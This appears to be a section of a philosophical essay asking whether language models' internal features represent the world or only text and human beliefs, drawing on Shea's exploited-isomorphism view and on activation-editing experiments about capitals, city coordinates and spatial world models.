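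Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's features have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, because training selects features under pressures unlike those on people. Such a feature could still represent something in the world, but only if training kept it for the information it carries about that thing.

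## Does the model's use of the structure single out the world?

A feature that can't take its reference from a word might still get it from how the model uses the feature. Many philosophers who think structure helps determine content require this kind of use. On their view, a structural correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, that is, uses it in a way that explains the system's success at a task.

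### Why use answers Newman

Like Newman, the philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that isomorphisms are too easy to find. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he adds that many systems don't rely on the isomorphisms they have, and proposes counting only those that a system uses.

The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and the cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity therefore corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. Place cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, and the rat may use these sequences to choose a short path to food.

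Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat exploitation as causal. A rat exploits the match between its inner map and a maze if intervening on how well they match would change how well the rat finds food there, provided the intervention doesn't affect the rat's success in some other way. The more distorted the map is, the worse the rat should be at finding food. They expect this to hold only within limits, because a map that copied every detail of the maze would take too long to use.

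Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map alone doesn't cause the rat's success, even though we can change the match between map and maze only by changing the map or the maze. The map affects what the rat does, but the maze also affects whether the rat finds the food. If we alter the place cells so that the rat turns left instead of right, it will miss the food, unless someone has moved the food to the left.

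This rules out nearly all the correspondences that Newman's theorem provides. The place cells match a drawer of coins under some relation, but shuffling the coins doesn't affect whether the rat finds food. We could also pair each cell with the wrong spot in the maze and write down whatever list of pairs makes the match perfect. If someone then moves a wall, the rat does worse, but the list still fits the cells, so the list can't explain why the rat does worse.

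The requirement also limits which relations among the inner states count. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their colours might correspond to something in the environment, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. The equivalent for a language model might be where on a chip the computer stores each vector.

A system may not use a correspondence, even a natural one. In some thermostats, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the heating on or off. Similar temperatures produce similar bends, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the thermostat doesn't use this similarity. It would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, as long as each shape still switched the heating correctly. A language model could likewise store every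 country's capital separately and answer correctly however the vectors were arranged.

Williams therefore sets two conditions for a language model. Its processing must respond to the relations among its features (causal sensitivity), and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things in question (success relevance).

### Does the arrangement of the vectors affect the output?

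*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence of causal sensitivity that Williams discusses. Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT2-Medium, a small 24-layer model, recalls capitals. They gave it a question about one country's capital with the answer, then the same question about Poland, and converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. The top prediction was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The change came from a vector that layer 19 adds to the activations.

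Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the vector from the Polish example would work for other countries:

1. They gave the model a meaningless repeated string, such as "table mug free China", and stopped where it would next predict "China". Nothing in the string suggests capitals.
2. In layers 18 to 23, they replaced the vectors that the model would normally add at one stage of each layer with the vector from the Polish example.
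3. They checked whether "Beijing" moved up the list of likely next words.

On average, the capital rose from about tenth place to about third, and it became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries. In about 37% of cases the change had no real effect, perhaps because the model had never learned the capitals of some less familiar countries. Occasionally the change produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The same method had a weaker effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model.

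A vector taken from a question about Poland can turn "China" into "Beijing" only if the step from country to capital is similar in both cases. So for at least some countries, the output depends on how the vectors are arranged. Williams speculates that the model may also work out the step from France to Paris in the example question and apply it to Poland, but says this needs more research. The output could also depend on this relation without depending on others, such as distance.

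A vector can belong to several structures at once. The vector for "boat" may carry information about vehicles and water, as well as the word's first letter and its rhymes. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that arithmetic on meanings works only within the part of activation space that carries meaning, and finds another part that supports arithmetic on spelling. A model could therefore use one structure to answer a question about boats and another to find a rhyme.

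The effect of a change can also depend on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations along one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts, but could have the opposite effect at a different point in a conversation. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require the link between match and success to be stable across many background conditions, so one successful edit in one kind of prompt is not enough to establish it.

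### Pushing cities off the map

Causal sensitivity does not determine what the structure corresponds to. The step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" matches both a relation between a country and a city and a relation between two words in sentences about capitals. We have to ask which match explains the model's success.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed how well a model's features match the map. They used GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and had it complete sentences that give a city and its region and end "is located in the country of". The procedure had four steps:

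1. They fitted a probe to predict each city's latitude and longitude from the model's activations.
2. They took the activations for a city's name in layer 12 and changed them in 80 small steps, each of which brought the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates.
3. They let the model finish the sentence with the changed activations and checked whether it named the right country.
4. They repeated the test, but moved the prediction away from the true coordinates.

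Moving towards the true coordinates produced fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand and raised the model's raw score for the right country by an average of 0.0118. Moving away from them reduced accuracy almost to zero and lowered that score by an average of 9.25. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, so more accurate coordinates couldn't help much.

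The method may also have contributed to this difference. Suppose the probe is linear and each step follows the slope of its squared error. A step towards the truth multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k*, and a step away multiplies it by 1 + *k*, where *k* depends on the step size and the probe's weights. If *k* is 0.05, after 80 steps the error has either shrunk to about 2% of its original size or grown to about 50 times it. The steps away from the truth have therefore moved the activations nearly 50 times as far, and a change that large might disrupt the model in any direction.

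A random change of the same size would test this. Chen and colleagues report that random noise made no difference in a related experiment, where a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer, but they report no such control for the model's own prediction of the next word. In a more specific test with the classifier, they moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

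A model needs little of a map's structure to name a city's country, though. Each city's vector only has to lie in a region that the model associates with the right country, wherever those regions are. The thermostat was similar, since each shape of the strip only had to correspond to the right temperature. Asking which of two cities is nearer to Lyon would better test whether the model uses distances.

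The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of matching the world from the effect of matching the text. Moving Tokyo's vector away from its true coordinates may also move it away from the vectors for other Japanese cities and for words that often occur with them. If the model relied only on word associations and matched the map as a side effect, accuracy could fall in the same way. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues would need to vary the match with the text as well and compare the two effects. Williams also questions their decision to measure success by true answers, since GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text.

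### When would "Warsaw" be a success?

The measure matters in the earlier case, where Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word.

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to decide what its task is, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière use history to decide a state's function. An outcome counts as success if past outcomes of that kind led the system to develop or keep the behaviour, as catching flies did for frogs.

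For a language model, the relevant history is its training. In next-token training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is −log *p* if the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next. Suppose a fraction *q* of the relevant sentences continue with "Warsaw" and the rest with "Kraków". If the model gives "Warsaw" probability *p* and "Kraków" probability 1 − *p*, its average loss is

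−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), and so where *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. The location of Poland's government affects training only if it changes what people write. Williams concludes that a model with only this training succeeds by producing probable text, so "Warsaw" remains a success until people start writing something else.

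Williams allows that such a model might still predict text by representing facts. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capital and then introduce a mistake. Its features for capitals would represent the world, even though its overall task was to predict text.

The causal test of exploitation makes this harder to defend. We can change the match between the model's features and the world by changing either one, for example by moving Poland's capital. If the text stays the same, the model predicts it as well as before, although its features now match Poland less well. If the text changes too, the model's predictions get worse, but the same change in the text would worsen them equally if the capital hadn't moved. The match with the text therefore seems to explain the model's success, and the match with the world helps only to the extent that the text follows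 the world.

Someone could reply that the city helps explain why the feature was useful during training, since people wrote "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital. But people also wrote it because they believed that Warsaw was the capital, and the reply gives us no reason to choose the city over the belief.

### Raters, answer keys and tools

Many models also learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Raters may be told to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, so false answers tend to lose because they are false. Williams argues that giving true answers is therefore part of such a model's task, and "Warsaw" would become a failure as soon as the capital moved. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein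 and Levinstein similarly distinguish next-token training, which puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, from later training, which adds other rewards.

But raters can judge answers only by what they believe or can find out. Until news of the move to Kraków spread, most raters would prefer "Warsaw", and training would discourage the true answer. Lasting misconceptions have the same effect. If most raters think that Reno is east of San Diego, they will prefer answers that repeat the mistake. Training rewards answers that match raters' beliefs even when those beliefs are false, so human belief is still a rival target.

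This doesn't show that the features are about beliefs, because the link between the world and the reward is indirect in animals too. A rat learns partly from how food tastes, so an artificial sweetener can fool it. But we needn't say that the rat represents only tastes, since rats evolved to like sweetness because sweet things usually nourished them. Developers could play a role like evolution's by choosing accurate raters, asking them to look things up and discarding ratings that prove wrong. The truth would then help explain why the raters reward what they do. This is more plausible for capitals, which are easy to check, than for mistakes that nobody thinks to check.

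Developers can take raters' beliefs out of the process by rewarding outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Code that doesn't work will fail good tests even if everyone expects it to pass. However, this training gives a function only to the features that help the model write code. It doesn't affect what the model's features for cities are about unless those features also help the code pass.

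For geography, it matters where the correct answers come from. An answer key that gives "Warsaw" for Poland is just more text, and it would be out of date if Poland moved its capital. A list of distances calculated from satellite measurements is better, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about them.

Tools could connect a model's success with the world more directly. Suppose a language model plans delivery routes, sends them to drivers as text and receives the delivery times, and training rewards it for fast deliveries. If its features put a town in the wrong place, the deliveries will take longer, whatever people have written or believe about the town. The features' match with the roads would then explain the model's success, much as the match with the maze explains the rat's. But if the model only looks up distances in an online map and training rewards it for agreeing with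 them, the map's database becomes a rival target.

The route planner's inputs and outputs are still only text, so a text-only model's success can depend on the world. Williams sets aside models that can act on the world, such as one that controls a robot, and calls a model that can use a web browser an intermediate case.

### Shifting the geometry towards the truth or the text

Williams proposes an experiment to determine which match a model exploits. It needs cases where the true relation differs from the statistics of text, such as the capitals of Australia (Canberra, not Sydney) and Nigeria (Abuja, not Lagos). Suppose that some layer uses roughly the same step *r* from each country's vector to its capital's vector, as Merullo and colleagues found. One version of the experiment would be:

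1. Shift the vectors in that layer so that Australia + *r* lands closer to Canberra, Nigeria + *r* lands closer to Abuja, and so on for other countries.
2. Start again from the original vectors and shift them by the same amount towards Sydney, Lagos and the other cities that occur most often with their countries.
3. Compare how much each shift improves the model's performance. For a model trained only on next tokens, performance means how well it predicts real text. For a model that also learned from human feedback, it means how often its answers are true.

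If the model exploits the true relation, the shift towards Canberra and Abuja should help more in at least one layer. Researchers could also weaken each match by the same amount, and weakening the match that the model exploits should do more harm.

A shift towards Canberra might simply make the model output "Canberra". To avoid this, researchers could include questions that depend on the capital without asking for its name, such as how far an ambassador to Australia would have to travel to reach the sea.

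A fair rival is harder to find. Text also states that Canberra is the capital, so an answer of Canberra would be evidence only against a rival based on simple counts of which names occur together. To test the stronger textual rival, we need cases where most text is wrong, such as a recent change of capital or a common misconception. Raters will often be wrong in these cases too. Counting true answers as successes could then give the opposite result from counting highly rated ones, so the experiment can't settle what the model's task is.

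Some recent experiments come close to parts of this design. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) edits the position of a taxi in a model that predicts the taxi's next move. The researchers chose pairs of intersections, *X* and *T*, that are each one move from the same goal but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they subtracted the feature for *X* from the activations and added the feature for *T*. In 93.0% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the move that leads from *T* to the goal. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8.0% of scenes when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

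This is good evidence of exploitation. The taxi was still at *X*, and the edited model chose the wrong move because the feature no longer matched the taxi's position. But the streets also determine which sequences of moves are possible, so the structure of the streets is hard to separate from that of the sequences. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar worry about Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Editing its features for the board changes the moves it predicts, but the rules of Othello work like a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others.

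*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) moves objects within a space that researchers found in a model's activations and asks the model where an object is. The answer agreed with the edit in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 of 100 cases for "right". This is strong evidence that positions in the space causally affect the model's answers. But the score measures agreement with the edit rather than with any actual scene, so it doesn't show which match explains the model's success.

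*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies shapes in the activations of models doing arithmetic, includes a control that the experiment on capitals would also need. Before attributing a shape to a concept, the paper checks whether a list of related concepts could account for it. It also checks whether changing the shape affects the model's answer, and some shapes fail one test or the other. For cities, the list would have to include how often people mention a city and where they think it is. Such a control can rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers thought to list.

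### What use leaves open

The choice of task affects what the features are about. If researchers could stipulate the task, content would depend on their choice. Williams uses the history of training to avoid this, but that history is open to interpretation too. Developers often filter training text for quality, so "Warsaw" may be common in it partly because reliable sources give the right capital. In that case, truth had some influence even on next-token training. A model may also go through several kinds of training, each of which may have kept the same feature for a different reason.

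Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto with the compass pointing the wrong way will keep getting lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that a system's use of the information in a representation enable robust behaviour, which includes reliably getting lost.

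However, the map was already a map of Toronto before anyone misread it, because mapmakers based it on that city. The example shows that a representation can keep its content when it is misused, but not that it can get content without ever contributing to success. Dropping the success requirement also removes a way to exclude rival interpretations. The lost visitor's turns would be right for a city laid out the other way round, so they alone don't establish that the map is of Toronto. Yetman also requires the map to carry information about Toronto, but a language model's features carry information about text and beliefs as well as the world, and Yetman takes no position on which of these the features represent.

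Success doesn't always single out one content either. Williams describes the frog's target as flies or nutritious objects, and for most frogs, catching one has meant catching the other. Similarly, when a model names a capital correctly, its answer has nearly always matched the actual capital, what well-informed people believe and what reliable texts state. If a capital has never moved and nobody gets it wrong, the model's record of success may not separate the three. If the model's feature for Warsaw is about the city and not about people's beliefs, the history of the word "Warsaw" may have to explain why.
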